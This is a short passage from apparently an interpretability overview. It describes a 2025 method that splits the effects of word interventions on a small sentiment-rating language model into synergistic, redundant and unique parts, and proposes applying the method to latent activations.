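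Researchers can also decompose the effects of interventions. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) does this for a small language model that rates how positive a sentence is. The interventions add words to phrases such as "this movie is". The words in "horribly bad" have a largely redundant negative effect. The words in "not bad" have strong positive synergy, because "not" reverses "bad", and some negative redundancy, because the model treats each word as negative by itself. The same approach could take two concepts as the interventions and a latent's activation as the outcome, which would at least show that the concepts cause the latent to fire. Researchers would still need to change the latent to show how the network uses it.
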